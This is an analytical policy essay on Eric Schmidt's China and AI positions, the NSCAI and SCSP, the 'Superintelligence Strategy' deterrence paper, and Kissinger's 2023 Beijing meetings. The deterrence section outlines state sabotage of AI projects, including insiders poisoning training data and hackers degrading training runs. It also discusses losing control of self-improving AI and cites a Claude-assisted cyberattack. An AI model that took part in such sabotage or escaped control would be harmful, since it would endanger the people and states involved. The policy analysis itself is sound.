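Schmidt has the longest public record on China of the men who worked with Kissinger on AI, and parts of it seem to conflict. In 2021 he told Americans that they had to win the AI competition with China. In 2025 he told an audience in Shanghai that the two countries could reach an agreement as long as they had common goals. A few months earlier, he had co-written a paper on how states might sabotage each other's AI projects. It matters whether these statements form a consistent policy, because a go-between is of little use to either government if nobody can tell what he stands for.

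Schmidt at first supported engagement with China. At Google he wanted American internet companies to operate there, and after a major cyberattack on the company in 2009 he argued for staying on the mainland. Northrop (2022) recounts in *The Bridge Builder*, a profile for The Wire China, that he lost that argument. She writes that he changed his mind about engagement between 2018 and 2021. By 2022 he was telling her that the contest between China and the West over technology platforms would be "the defining event of the rest of our lives".

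### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

The defense authorization act for 2019 created the commission. Its mandate did not mention China, but its final report, published in March 2021, mentioned the country more than 600 times, according to Northrop. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, said they wanted to race "together with partners" toward things like new vaccines, but that the United States "must win" the AI competition with China. They called China's use of AI at home "a chilling precedent" for anyone who valued individual liberty, and described the country as already an AI peer in many areas.

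NSCAI wanted the federal government to spend $40 billion a year on AI research. It also wanted perhaps $35 billion to revive American chipmaking, because a single plant 110 miles from China made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. The microelectronics summary in *The Final Report* set the goal of staying at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries. A new Technology Competitiveness Council, under the vice president, would run the effort from the White House.

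The commission also wanted talks with China. *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, NSCAI's main chapter on China, opposed cutting all ties between the two countries' researchers and companies. It recommended "targeted disentanglement" in sensitive sectors and a regular high-level dialogue on science and technology. In its more detailed *Blueprint for Action*, the commission wrote that the United States could cooperate with China where this served the national interest and "from a position of strength". It proposed that the State Department lead talks on shared problems such as climate change and on disputes over data, standards and intellectual property. A separate security dialogue would deal with AI in weapons, so that quarrels over other subjects could not interrupt it. China suspended military talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, which showed how hard it would be to protect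 a security dialogue from other disputes.

China had resisted a security dialogue for nearly a decade, but a footnote in NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* cites growing evidence that it had become interested in formal talks on military AI. Chinese experts had joined several Track II dialogues on the subject over the previous year, "potentially signaling" that Beijing wanted official contact. The commission, an official American body, thus used unofficial talks to gauge Chinese intentions. This is a modest example of private diplomacy's influence, since the commission only advised the government, but it was published before any claim of credit.

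The same chapter recommended that the United States affirm that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and press Russia and China to say the same. The commission admitted that nobody could verify such promises but thought they could still help. It compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, but its description fits what game theorists call an assurance game better. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other side does, so an unenforceable promise is useless. The commission was describing countries that would rather keep humans in charge of their launch decisions as long as they believe others are doing so. Promises can help such countries even without inspectors, because a country that expects the others to keep their promises gains nothing by breaking its own.

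The commission did, however, reject a global ban on autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* quotes one of its reasons, that commitments from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones". It is odd that the commission dismissed China's word on autonomous weapons but asked for it on nuclear weapons. This is probably because a ban would have taken away weapons that the United States wanted, whereas the nuclear pledge restated existing American policy, so the United States would give up nothing even if China was lying.

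Schmidt has most clearly influenced government policy on competition with China. Northrop reported that by June 2022, 54 pieces of legislation that the commission had written were law. Schmidt had this influence as chairman of the commission, which Congress had set up, rather than as a private envoy.

Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Stanford, told Northrop that the commission had an incentive to exaggerate China's abilities and that the United States had "an enduring lead". American models are still ahead, though by much less than "enduring" suggests. Ding also doubted that AI would have a huge effect on national security within a decade, a judgment that looks wrong after Mythos.

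### The private successor

In the summer of 2020, while the commission was still at work, Schmidt also put together a private China Strategy Group to prepare a technology policy for the Biden administration. He co-led the group, and two of its members, Elizabeth Economy and Jason Matheny, later joined that administration. When the commission ended in 2021, he founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) to continue its work outside government, and about a dozen of the commission's staff moved to SCSP. According to Northrop, the idea came from the Special Studies Project, which Kissinger ran with Nelson Rockefeller in the 1950s in response to the Cold War. Fortune (2025) reported that Schmidt was still SCSP's chair and main funder in June 2025.

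SCSP was no more conciliatory than its predecessor. SCSP (2022) recommended a military strategy called Offset-X, meant to get around China's military advances and let American forces operate more freely in the Indo-Pacific. SCSP's *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness*, published in autumn 2022, opens with a letter from Kissinger and lists "The Six Challenges the United States Must Win" on its contents page. About two months later, Kissinger warned his audience at Washington National Cathedral of a "mad race". He evidently saw no conflict between lending his name to a program for outcompeting China and asking Biden to talk to Xi.

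### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Schmidt put forward a different idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), written with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper is about what states will do as one of them approaches superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work.

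Hendrycks and colleagues expect the danger to come from what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human help. Suppose a developer has an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and makes 10,000 copies of it. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold overall, ten years of development would fit into one. A state that managed this might gain a permanent military advantage, but it might also lose control of the resulting AI. Either outcome would endanger its rivals, so Hendrycks and colleagues think the rivals would act rather than wait.

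The rivals would start by spying on the project. They could then sabotage it secretly, by coercing insiders to tamper with training data or having hackers degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, they could openly attack a data center's cooling system or power supply. Missile strikes would be the last step before wider hostilities. A government that expects these responses has little reason to start a bid for dominance. The three authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and believe the great powers are already close to it. They say they are describing an incentive that states already have, not recommending attacks.

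The deterrent works only if spies discover the project in time and its owner cannot protect it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that protection is impractical because an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and push total costs into the hundreds of billions of dollars, while insiders and hackers could still get in. Both governments must also behave rationally, and each must be able to tell a dangerous project from a data center that only runs consumer services.

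That last condition is the hardest to meet. A state would launch nuclear retaliation after an attack that nobody could mistake, but it would carry out this kind of sabotage based on a guess about what a project might become. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that a state can expect an attack if any rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk, so a mistaken belief would be enough. Secrecy is also a problem, because training runs often go wrong by themselves. That gives a saboteur cover, but a government that blames its own engineers has not learned to fear its rival. The paper does call for each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, and it is hard to see how that could happen unless the two governments discuss it.

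*Against racing to AGI*, a philosophical paper of July 2025, raises a further objection to mutual deterrence, which it treats as different from racing because each side slows the other down. If developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, it argues, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Developers have strong reasons to improve these defenses, which also keep out thieves. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want companies to guard their models more closely against terrorists.

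### How the deterrent differs from negotiated limits

Kissinger and Allison had hoped that the two powers would limit themselves out of shared interest. The deterrence paper relies on fear of punishment, which works without an agreement, and Hendrycks and colleagues count avoiding "lengthy treaty negotiations" as an advantage of MAIM. They reject a voluntary moratorium because it would forbid exactly the capabilities that armies want and because nobody could verify it, and they write that without "the threat of force, treaties will be reneged".

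To keep the standoff stable, the paper proposes formal understandings not to fortify data centers, modeled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defenses. The powers would also spell out which hostile acts they consider more serious than others, so that neither mistook a cyberattack for the start of a war. The threat of sabotage could push a state to accept inspections, possibly carried out by AI systems that would report only whether a site was building a forbidden model. The paper ends with the hope that prosperity will lead to détente, during which several countries would jointly supervise a slow approach to superintelligence and negotiate how to share the benefits.

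*Superintelligence Strategy* puts the threat first and the bargaining later. Kissinger and Allison's nuclear history follows the same order, with agreements coming after each side had learned that it could not attack safely. The main disagreement is about timing, since Kissinger and Allison wanted the presidents to start talking at once and *Superintelligence Strategy* does not begin with talks.

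The paper is also hard to reconcile with a simple wish to beat China. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China would see such a project by satellite and move to stop it. They want to shift attention from "winning the race to superintelligence" to deterrence. They still favor export controls, action against chip smuggling and more American chip factories. But an understanding not to fortify data centers would also bind the United States and leave its most ambitious projects open to Chinese sabotage. Schmidt and Work proposed no comparable restraint on the United States in 2021.

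### Shanghai, July 2025

Four months later Schmidt spoke at the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, in conversation with Harry Shum, a former executive vice-president of Microsoft who had interviewed Kissinger for the same conference in 2021. *Cooperation on AI hailed at WAIC* (Fan, 2025), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gives the fullest account. Schmidt cited Kissinger's view that two sides can agree if they have "common goals". He said that the two countries had built their diplomatic relations from nothing, and thought they could handle AI in a similar way.

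Schmidt also said the United States and China should meet to clarify whether AI may control weapons, copy itself and learn automatically. He said they should work together to keep the world stable and make sure that people can control these systems. Tang (2025), in *Google Ex-CEO Eric Schmidt Urges Global Cooperation on AI Rules*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds that Schmidt saw no current way to ensure that AI "plays by the rules".

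In Tang's paraphrase, Schmidt thought the United States and China could build an "AI technology alliance" in the way they had built diplomatic relations. Fan reports only that he said they could deal with current AI issues in a similar way. The two reports also word the Kissinger quotation differently, which suggests that at least one reporter was translating or summarizing. An alliance would be a surprising proposal from the founder of SCSP, and this evidence is too weak to treat it as his policy.

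On the day the conference opened, China published a plan for international cooperation on AI and Premier Li Qiang proposed a new global AI organization, according to Cheng's CNBC article *China releases AI action plan days after the U.S* (2025). Schmidt, a former head of Google, was useful to the hosts because he called for cooperation from the same stage. But he also made a point less welcome to them, noting that most of China's leading models are open and warning that anyone can use such a model and remove its safety restrictions.

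### The Kissinger essay, November 2025

Back in the United States, Schmidt again emphasized competition with China. In September he warned that the US could lose the AI race because China was applying the technology more widely, though he thought export controls had slowed China's pursuit of AGI, according to Benzinga's *US Could Lose AI Race To China, Warns Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2025).

Two months later, Time published Schmidt's *Why Kissinger Worried About AI* for the second anniversary of Kissinger's death. He argued that three developments of the past year were making AI harder to control. Models had become better at reasoning, they could act on a computer without supervision, and developers were publishing powerful ones for anyone to download. Each made the others more dangerous, because a model that can plan and act is a greater threat when no company can switch it off. He noted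 that the nuclear powers had agreed to restrict exports of enriched uranium and plutonium, but that there was "no equivalent mechanism" for AI.

An agreement of that kind would need China's participation, since Chinese companies release many of the best open models. But Schmidt mentioned China only as the home of DeepSeek and did not call for talks between the two governments, even though he was writing a tribute to Kissinger, who had spent his last years asking for them. He cited a cyberattack in which attackers used Anthropic's Claude to break into dozens of targets with little human help, and disclosed that he had invested in Anthropic. He did not mention that the company had blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. A writer trying to alarm Americans about China would hardly have left that out, though it could also have supported a case for talks.

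### Statements from 2026

In May 2026 Schmidt spoke in Washington at SCSP's exposition on AI and national competitiveness. The Chinese news site IT之家 covered the talk in June, after a video clip spread on Chinese social media. Its article *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026) reports him saying that he and others in government had worked very hard to keep AI chips out of China, and that the policy had seemed to succeed but was starting to fail. He said Chinese engineers had built top models on weaker hardware, including Huawei's Ascend chips. He liked that the United States had a real competitor, but he disliked China's promotion of open models because they were largely beyond the control of the United States or anyone else. He put the American lead at less than six months, whereas a year earlier he had put it at one to two years.

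At the Masters of Scale summit in San Francisco on 22 October 2026, Schmidt repeated the six-month estimate and predicted that most countries would use Chinese models, which were cheaper and quicker to deploy, according to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026). He also said that China was not America's enemy, that the competition was not zero-sum, and that the two sides should pursue rational dialogue and cooperation. He made both sets of remarks in the United States, and it is unclear whether he also went to China in 2026.

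### One policy or several?

There is a case that Schmidt has consistently favored negotiating from strength. The commission's *Blueprint for Action* combined competition and dialogue four years before he spoke in Shanghai, so he did not invent the combination to please a Chinese audience. At the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2021, he both supported restrictions on chipmaking equipment and called for early talks. Two of the issues he raised in Shanghai, self-replication and automatic learning, are close to dangers described in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The best evidence is that he complained about open models in Shanghai as well as in *Time* and in Washington, which he would not have done if he were simply telling each audience what it wanted to hear.

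Those who think he changes his message to suit his audience can point to what he left out there. Schmidt and Work had condemned China's use of AI for surveillance and repression in 2021, but neither Fan nor Tang reports any mention of it, or of export controls or sabotage. Chinese outlets might well have cut such remarks. The Time essay, written for American readers, discusses danger at length but never mentions talking to Beijing. A 2022 interview with Axios is even less flattering. He dismissed antitrust as a domestic matter and said "the real issue is we need to compete against China and win", Northrop reports. He then owned about $5.3 billion of stock in Google's parent company, so his warning about China was also an argument against antitrust action that could affect his own investment.

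Schmidt's San Francisco remarks are some evidence that he does not talk about cooperation only to Chinese audiences. The evidence is weaker because the account comes from China Daily, which had a strong incentive to lead with an American saying that China is not an enemy.

He has also changed his mind as circumstances changed, most clearly about export controls, which he praised in 2021 but thought were failing by 2026. But a shrinking American lead does not explain Shanghai, because he later said that at about that time he still believed the United States was one to two years ahead.

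"Negotiating from strength" describes the commission's plan better than the deterrence paper. In 2021 Schmidt wanted the United States to bargain from a lead. In 2025 he and his co-authors wanted stability to come from each side's ability to wreck the other's most dangerous projects, which does not require a lead. This change moved him closer to Kissinger, who had doubted that any country could keep a monopoly on a major technology.

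The view that Schmidt has been consistent is the stronger one, provided it allows for this change. His statements are mostly compatible, but some audiences hear more of the policy than others. He has talked to Americans about both rivalry and cooperation, while the published accounts of his remarks in Shanghai cover cooperation and the warning about open models. Tact could explain that difference on a public stage, but an envoy would have to be franker in private. He had an opportunity two days before the conference, when he met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Communist Party secretary, according to a city announcement reported by Cheng. Whether he raised chips or sabotage with Chen would be better evidence of his consistency than another speech.

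## What the meeting records show about access to Xi and senior officials

Kissinger's last visit to China left a much fuller public record than Schmidt's meeting in Shanghai. In July 2023, shortly after turning 100, he met the defense minister, the country's top diplomat and Xi Jinping on three consecutive days, and Chinese ministries or state media published an account of each conversation. The accounts show that he had access at the highest level, but they mention artificial intelligence in only one sentence, about the second meeting.

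### Three days in Beijing

Both governments had known about Kissinger's trip for at least a month, although CNN's Gan called it a surprise visit. Spokesman Matthew Miller said in the U.S. Department of State's *Department Press Briefing DPB #75* (2023) that Chinese officials had mentioned Kissinger's plans to Secretary of State Antony Blinken when Blinken was in Beijing in June. Radio Free Asia's *Kissinger meets China's President Xi* cites a South China Morning Post source who said that the plans were months old and that Kissinger's visit overlapped with that of John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, by coincidence. Miller's account is consistent with the plans being months old, but the coincidence is harder to check because the Chinese side decided whom each man saw and when.

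On Tuesday 18 July Kissinger met Li Shangfu, the defense minister, whom the United States had sanctioned in 2018 for buying Russian weapons. According to the Defense Ministry's statement, as reported in Global Times' *Chinese defense chief meets Kissinger* (2023), Li complained that some people in the US had failed to work in the same direction as China and had brought relations to their lowest point since diplomatic ties began. Kissinger said that he had come as a friend of China, that neither country could afford to treat the other as an adversary, and that the two militaries should communicate more. Ukrinform's *China's defense chief meets with ex-U.S. top diplomat Kissinger* includes Kissinger's remark, which Global Times left out, that repairing relations would take "historical and philosophical speculation".

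Kissinger met Wang Yi on Wednesday. Wang ran the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, which placed him above the foreign minister, Qin Gang. Wang told Kissinger that it was impossible to transform China and even more impossible to contain it, according to CGTN's *Attempts to 'transform' or 'contain' China are futile* (2023). He also wanted Washington to oppose Taiwanese independence openly, and said that American policy needed Kissinger's diplomatic acumen and Nixon's political courage. Kissinger replied that the two countries should treat each other as equals and stay in contact, and noted that he no longer held public office.

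Xi received Kissinger on Thursday in Villa 5 of the Diaoyutai State Guesthouse, where Kissinger had met Zhou Enlai in 1971. Wang attended, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Xi said the two countries had again reached a crossroads and that he hoped Kissinger and "other visionary people" in the United States would help bring relations back on track. Kissinger thanked him for choosing the building. He then spoke about the Shanghai Communiqué, the 1972 joint statement he had helped negotiate, and about how much Taiwan mattered to China.

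His hosts also gave him a birthday lunch in the same villa. Xinmin Weekly (2023) describes a landscape scroll of fresh flowers along the table and a cake of a hundred longevity peaches, ninety of them hidden inside a large one. The menu included Peking duck and West Lake fish in vinegar, and the magazine noted that he had first tasted such dishes in China 52 years earlier.

### The official visitors of that summer

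Biden's officials got a cooler welcome. Blinken spent seven and a half hours with Qin in June, then met Wang, and finally had what Pacific Forum (2023) calls "a brief sit-down" with Xi. Janet Yellen, the treasury secretary, came in early July and did not see Xi. Neither did Kerry, who met Premier Li Qiang on the day Kissinger met the defense minister and who met Vice President Han Zheng the next day, according to Radio Free Asia's *Kissinger meets China's top diplomat as Kerry wraps up climate talks*.

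Xi sat at the head of a table when he received Blinken's delegation, but sat level with Kissinger across a small tea table, according to Newser's summary of a CNN report.

Protocol explains part of this, since heads of state often leave treasury secretaries and climate envoys to their deputies, and a meeting with a country's second-ranking leader is hardly a snub. But Xi also met people that summer who held no office. Days before Blinken arrived, he met Bill Gates and told him that China "pins hopes on American people", according to Bloomberg's *China enlists Kissinger to translate as US talks hit brick wall*. In the same week that he met Kissinger, he received Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, whose successor was expanding military ties with Washington.

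The contrast between Kissinger's access and that of US officials was sharpest at the Defense Ministry. Li met Kissinger after refusing in June to meet Lloyd Austin, the US secretary of defense, at a forum in Singapore. The BBC reported that Beijing gave the sanctions as its reason for refusing. The sanctions did not legally prevent a meeting, and Miller said that the United States thought it would be appropriate for Austin to meet Li and that Kissinger had broken no rule by meeting him. But Beijing wanted the sanctions lifted first. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Bloomberg that by letting Li see Kissinger, "who is seen as friendly and reasonable", China was presenting American policy as the reason the two militaries were not talking. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the White House publicly regretted that a private citizen could get a meeting that the defense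 secretary could not.

Blinken nevertheless came away with more than Kissinger did. He and Qin agreed to set up working groups on particular disputes, and Pacific Forum found that these were operating in August, even though Beijing had by then removed Qin as foreign minister, five weeks after the talks. Kerry reached no new agreement, according to Pierson, Wang and Wong in the New York Times, but his visit helped restart climate talks that China had suspended after Pelosi's trip to Taiwan. Unsurprisingly, the published accounts of Kissinger's meetings contain no agreements, since he had no power to make any. His lack of authority may also have made him easier to receive, because Xi could be warm to him without conceding anything to Biden.

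The US administration could also quietly send its own envoy to Beijing. William Burns, the CIA director whom Kissinger had suggested for his AI advisory group, made an undisclosed trip there before Blinken's visit. The published account of the trip does not connect it with AI.

### AI in the Chinese accounts

AI does not appear in the accounts of the meeting with Li in Global Times and Ukrinform, or in the longer version by Jiang (2023), *Country's path of peaceful development boon for world*, published by China Daily. All three draw on the same Defense Ministry statement, so they show only that the ministry left the subject out. Li and Kissinger talked about military communication, and AI in weapons would have been a natural topic for them, but there is no record that either raised it.

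The meeting with Wang is different because several outlets reported that AI came up. CGTN, the state broadcaster's English channel, ended its report by saying that the two men also discussed Ukraine and AI. Global Times' *Wang Yi meets Kissinger, saying US' China policy needs Kissinger's diplomatic wisdom* (2023) closes with nearly the same sentence. Caixin Global (2023), a Chinese business outlet, listed Taiwan, Ukraine and AI in the caption to a Foreign Ministry photograph, and Newser attributed the point to "officials". The similar wording suggests that all of these reports go back to the ministry's summary, so they should count as one source. It is a good source for the fact that AI came up, since the ministry knew what had been discussed and had no obvious reason to invent this.

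The sentence does not show who brought up AI, how long they discussed it or what Wang thought. Kissinger probably raised it. He had told The Economist in April that he was already putting his plan for AI talks to people with access to China's leaders. Wang was well placed to hear it because he would oversee any official talks with the United States and attended Kissinger's meeting with Xi the next day. The record therefore shows that a senior Chinese official discussed AI with Kissinger four months before Biden and Xi endorsed an official dialogue on it. It is reasonable to guess that Kissinger put his proposal for a presidential advisory group to Wang, but the record does not show that he did.

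Neither the Foreign Ministry's summary of the meeting with Xi nor Xinhua's *Xi meets with Henry Kissinger* (2023) mentions AI, but it may still have been discussed. The day before, Xinhua's *Senior Chinese diplomat meets with Henry Kissinger* (2023) left AI and Ukraine out of its English account of the Wang meeting, although two other state outlets reported both. Without those two reports, there would be no Chinese evidence that AI came up during the visit.

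Kissinger's later statements do not supply the details missing from the meeting records. *Prof. Wang Jisi Meets with Dr. Henry Kissinger* (Hu, 2023) describes a conversation in New York on 11 October between Kissinger and Wang Jisi, one of China's best-known scholars of the United States. Kissinger spoke fondly of his reception in July. Hu lists the topics as US–China relations, the Middle East and unnamed "other issues". Two days later Kissinger and Allison published *The Path to AI Arms Control*, which does not mention that Kissinger had met Xi twelve weeks earlier.

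That omission may mean that Xi had not said anything encouraging, since an encouraging word from him would have been the best argument available to two men urging Biden to raise AI with Xi. It may also mean that Kissinger was being discreet, since an envoy who publishes what a leader told him in private is unlikely to be invited back, and Kissinger had been invited back for half a century.

Kissinger was more open about his own views. In a video address to the Bund Summit, a finance conference in Shanghai, he said that separating the two economies would harm both countries' ability to manage AI. He wanted them to regulate it together without either trying to dominate, according to the South China Morning Post's *Henry Kissinger warns US-China decoupling would harm AI governance*. Chinese officials could have learned his general position without meeting him.

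### His standing in Washington

Miller said Kissinger was in Beijing "under his own volition, not acting on behalf of the United States Government." US officials also told CNN's Hansler and Atwood that he was not carrying messages for the Biden administration.

Some observers doubted this. Ukrinform wrote that one apparent aim of the trip was to convey Washington's worry about the lack of military contact. Kissinger did tell Li that the two militaries should talk, but he had wanted that for years and would not have needed instructions to say it. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University in Shanghai described a message going the other way, that efforts to change or contain China would fail. He told Global Times, in a comment quoted by Radio Free Asia, that Wang had "delivered this message to the Biden administration through the talks with Kissinger". If Wu was right, China was using Kissinger as a back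 channel, although Chinese ministers were already giving that message in public and could have given it to Kerry that same day.

Statements made while Kissinger was in China or just after he left make it likely that he briefed US officials when he got home. Miller knew of no planned conversation, but said it would not surprise him if Kissinger briefed officials, as he had done "a number of times, dating back decades". John Kirby of the National Security Council told reporters that the White House was looking forward to hearing from him. The South China Morning Post's source also expected him to share his impressions with the government. None of these statements establishes that a briefing took place, who attended or whether AI was on the agenda.

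His access in Washington was also weaker than in Beijing. Every president since Nixon had invited Kissinger to the White House, but he said in a 2022 interview that he had not heard from Biden since Biden took office, Bloomberg reported. That December he criticized the administration's approach to China, saying its attempts at dialogue usually began with "a statement of Chinese iniquities", according to the BBC. This was a serious handicap for a go-between, because his plan for AI depended on both presidents taking it up, and as of July 2023 the public record showed only Xi making time for him.

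### Why Beijing keeps "old friends"

Dennis Wilder, a former head of China analysis at the CIA, thought the visit looked like "a deliberate Chinese strategy" to court people who might change opinions in Washington. He told Pierson and colleagues that China was mobilizing those with a vested interest in its economy and in good relations. Elon Musk, Apple's Tim Cook and JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon had all visited that year, and some business leaders received high-level meetings of the kind China usually gives senior foreign officials.

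Chinese scholars described a similar practice in friendlier terms. Sun Chenghao works at Tsinghua, the university on the Chinese side of the AI dialogue with Brookings. He told Chen (2023), in *Xi hails Kissinger's role in ties, says China and US can prosper*, that Kissinger represented the "rational voices" in America and that gathering such voices to influence the US government was important. Xie Feng, China's new ambassador in Washington, said that week that many Americans supported better relations but were afraid to speak up, and that his job was to find them one by one.

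Zhu Feng of Nanjing University thought the welcome reflected Beijing's worry about how to persuade American policy elites to ease what he called their "strategic suppression of China", at a time when voices like Kissinger's were becoming rare. In a social media post, the Chinese commentator Zhou Zhixing argued that Xi's warmth toward people like Kissinger exposed China's failure to connect with younger American experts, many of whom had studied in China and spoke Chinese. Zhou thought China had no comparable group of young people for them to talk to (Tsui, 2023, *What Xi's meeting with 'old friend' Kissinger says about US-China relations*).

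Zhu and Zhou are more persuasive than Wilder about how well the strategy was working. A government with good connections in the Biden administration would have had less need of Kissinger, who left office in 1977. The practice also served other purposes. Yun Sun said that China wanted to show companies that cooperation, "and following Beijing's rules, will be rewarding". This mattered more after Chinese officials had raided American consulting firms or questioned their staff. Pictures of Xi with a smiling, 100-year-old Kissinger presumably also helped with audiences at home.

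These analysts explained the welcome by talking about Taiwan, trade, investment and technology restrictions, and none attributed it to Kissinger's work on AI. Sun Chenghao doubted that Washington would stop treating China as a strategic rival, but hoped it would at least stop "wantonly cracking down on Chinese firms" in the technology sector. Beijing therefore wanted Kissinger's help with other things, which gave it reason to receive him and listen politely to his fears about AI. Its reasons had little to do with those he gave for wanting to discuss AI, and some pointed toward a bargain over chips that his published plan did not contain.

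Two Western observers doubted that the old friends achieved much even on China's own terms. George Magnus of Oxford University's China Centre told Bloomberg that Kissinger's role was unlikely to lead to anything of "substance", and that China would love to find a new Kissinger it could depend on. James Zimmerman, a former chairman of the American Chamber of Commerce in Beijing, called the visit "nostalgia at best", according to Tsui.

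### Allison's visit and access after Kissinger

When Kissinger died that November, Xi called him "a good old friend of the Chinese people", according to Radio Free Asia's *Last handshake in Beijing*. Kissinger's co-author Graham Allison spent nine days in Beijing in March 2024, according to the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson. On 26 March he met one-on-one with Wang Yi, who was foreign minister again by then. The next day he and a group of American business executives met Xi.

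Allison told the Crimson he had gone in his "personal capacity" and did not represent the US government. His assistant said the main purpose of the meeting with Wang was "to discuss avenues of escaping Thucydides's Trap", Allison's name for the danger of war between a rising power and a ruling one. A week after the visit, Biden and Xi spoke by phone for the first time since their November summit. Allison said he had nothing to do with the call.

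The Crimson's account contains nothing about AI. Allison had published his case for US–China talks on AI only five months before, so he probably mentioned it to Wang in a private meeting, but there is no direct evidence that he did. His stated purpose was avoiding war in general, a subject he had worked on for much longer.

The trip shows that access to Wang and Xi did not end with Kissinger, but it is less clear that Allison inherited that access from him. Xi had brought up the Thucydides trap in a 2015 speech in Seattle, to deny that it existed, so Allison had a reputation in Beijing that did not depend on his friendship with Kissinger. Allison also got less of Xi's attention. Kissinger's meeting was arranged around him, in a building chosen for his sake, whereas Allison saw Xi as part of a group made up largely of executives. Schmidt's known meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 was with the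 city's party secretary, a powerful official but well below Xi. In this small sample, Kissinger's associates could still reach senior people in China, but only Kissinger had a personal meeting with Xi.

### From a readout to influence

When two governments meet, each usually publishes its own summary, and readers can compare them. Kissinger was a private citizen, so readers could not make that comparison. Miller had no update on the trip, and nearly everything the public knows about what Kissinger said in those three days comes from his hosts.

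According to CGTN, Kissinger told Wang that "one-China" was a solemn commitment the United States had made in the Shanghai Communiqué. The communiqué is considerably more guarded. In it, the United States acknowledged that Chinese people on both sides of the Taiwan Strait maintained that there was one China, and said it did not challenge that position. Kissinger had negotiated this wording and knew it well. He may have used China's preferred language out of courtesy to his hosts, or a ministry official may have edited his remarks to match it. Because the summary is this imprecise about Taiwan, the most sensitive subject in the relationship, it can't establish what he proposed on AI, which it covers in no more than one sentence.

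His request for more military communication is the only point in these accounts that can be checked against later events. Li Haidong, a professor at the China Foreign Affairs University, told Global Times on the day of the meeting that the visit had at least "facilitated the normalization of communication channels". But military communication did not return to normal for months. Li Shangfu never held formal talks with Austin, and Beijing dismissed Li in October. China agreed to resume the military talks only when Xi met Biden in November. Kissinger's advice may have contributed to that decision, but officials on both sides had been working toward it through their own channels.

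## Accounts of the private dialogues on AI

Kissinger's hosts in Beijing published summaries of his last visit, but he and Allison disclosed much less about their private work on AI. Most of what outsiders know about that work comes from one paragraph Allison wrote after Kissinger died. The organizers of a separate dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have been far more open about its dates, funders and methods. Kissinger had no known part in that dialogue, but it is the best guide to how such talks work.

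### The Kissinger–Allison seminar

Allison (2023), in *How Henry Kissinger Shaped My Life*, recalled telling Kissinger that AI was "a bridge too far" for two men who were not technical experts. Kissinger persisted, and Schmidt tutored them both. For about two years before Kissinger's death, he and Allison co-chaired what Allison called a "small, high-level AI seminar". Kissinger pressed its members to consider whether and how anyone could constrain the most catastrophic uses of AI. Allison named five members but did not say the list was complete: Schmidt, Mundie, the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google.

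This is almost certainly the group of technology leaders that Kissinger and Allison mention in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, since both accounts give the same two years. It would have started around the end of 2021, so it was probably separate from the small seminars that led to *The Age of AI*, published that autumn.

Allison mentioned no Chinese members. If there were none, the seminar was not a Track II dialogue. It was more like the professors' Saturday meetings on nuclear weapons that Kissinger admired, except that several members had a financial stake in the technology they discussed. The seminar's only documented results are publications. Allison saw its influence in books by Suleyman and Hoffman and in the one Kissinger and Schmidt were then writing.

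The evidence of contact with China is thinner. Kissinger and Allison wrote that they had held discussions with "key scientists in both governments", but gave no names, dates or places. A scientist "in" the Chinese government could be a ministry official or a professor at a state university who sometimes advises one. An official could have reported the conversation to superiors as part of the job, but a professor might have had nobody to report it to. Allison's later essay does not mention these discussions. The Nixon Foundation goes further, saying that Kissinger at 100 was "carrying out diplomatic efforts" to start AI arms limitation talks. The foundation is devoted to Nixon's legacy and is a sympathetic source, and its claim may refer to Kissinger's July trip, to the unnamed scientists or to something else.

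The seminar's meeting dates, sponsor and full membership remain undisclosed. It is also undisclosed whether serving officials attended or received its conclusions, which matters most for judging its influence.

### Mundie's exchanges with Tsinghua and Chinese companies

Mundie later held his own talks with Chinese counterparts, which The Wall Street Journal reported on 6 May 2026 in an article mainly about plans for official talks. According to Digital Watch's summary of that article, *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders' summit*, his counterparts came from Tsinghua and major AI companies. Participants told the Journal that the talks had focused on frontier-model safety, technical guardrails and strategic stability, which broadly means keeping either side from thinking it must strike first.

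These exchanges were much closer to Track II than the seminar was. They also included Chinese companies, which matters because companies build the models and know which safeguards they use, while government scientists might not know.

The companies' names, the dates and places of the meetings, the sponsor and the other American participants have not been disclosed. The exchanges may have grown out of Kissinger's seminar, since Mundie belonged to it and co-wrote *Genesis*, but that is an inference. The description of the topics comes from participants, who had some reason to make the exchanges sound substantial because both governments were then deciding whether to hold their own talks. Reuters' *US, China weigh launch of official discussions on AI, WSJ reports* (2026) noted that the agency could not immediately verify the Journal's report.

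### How the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue works

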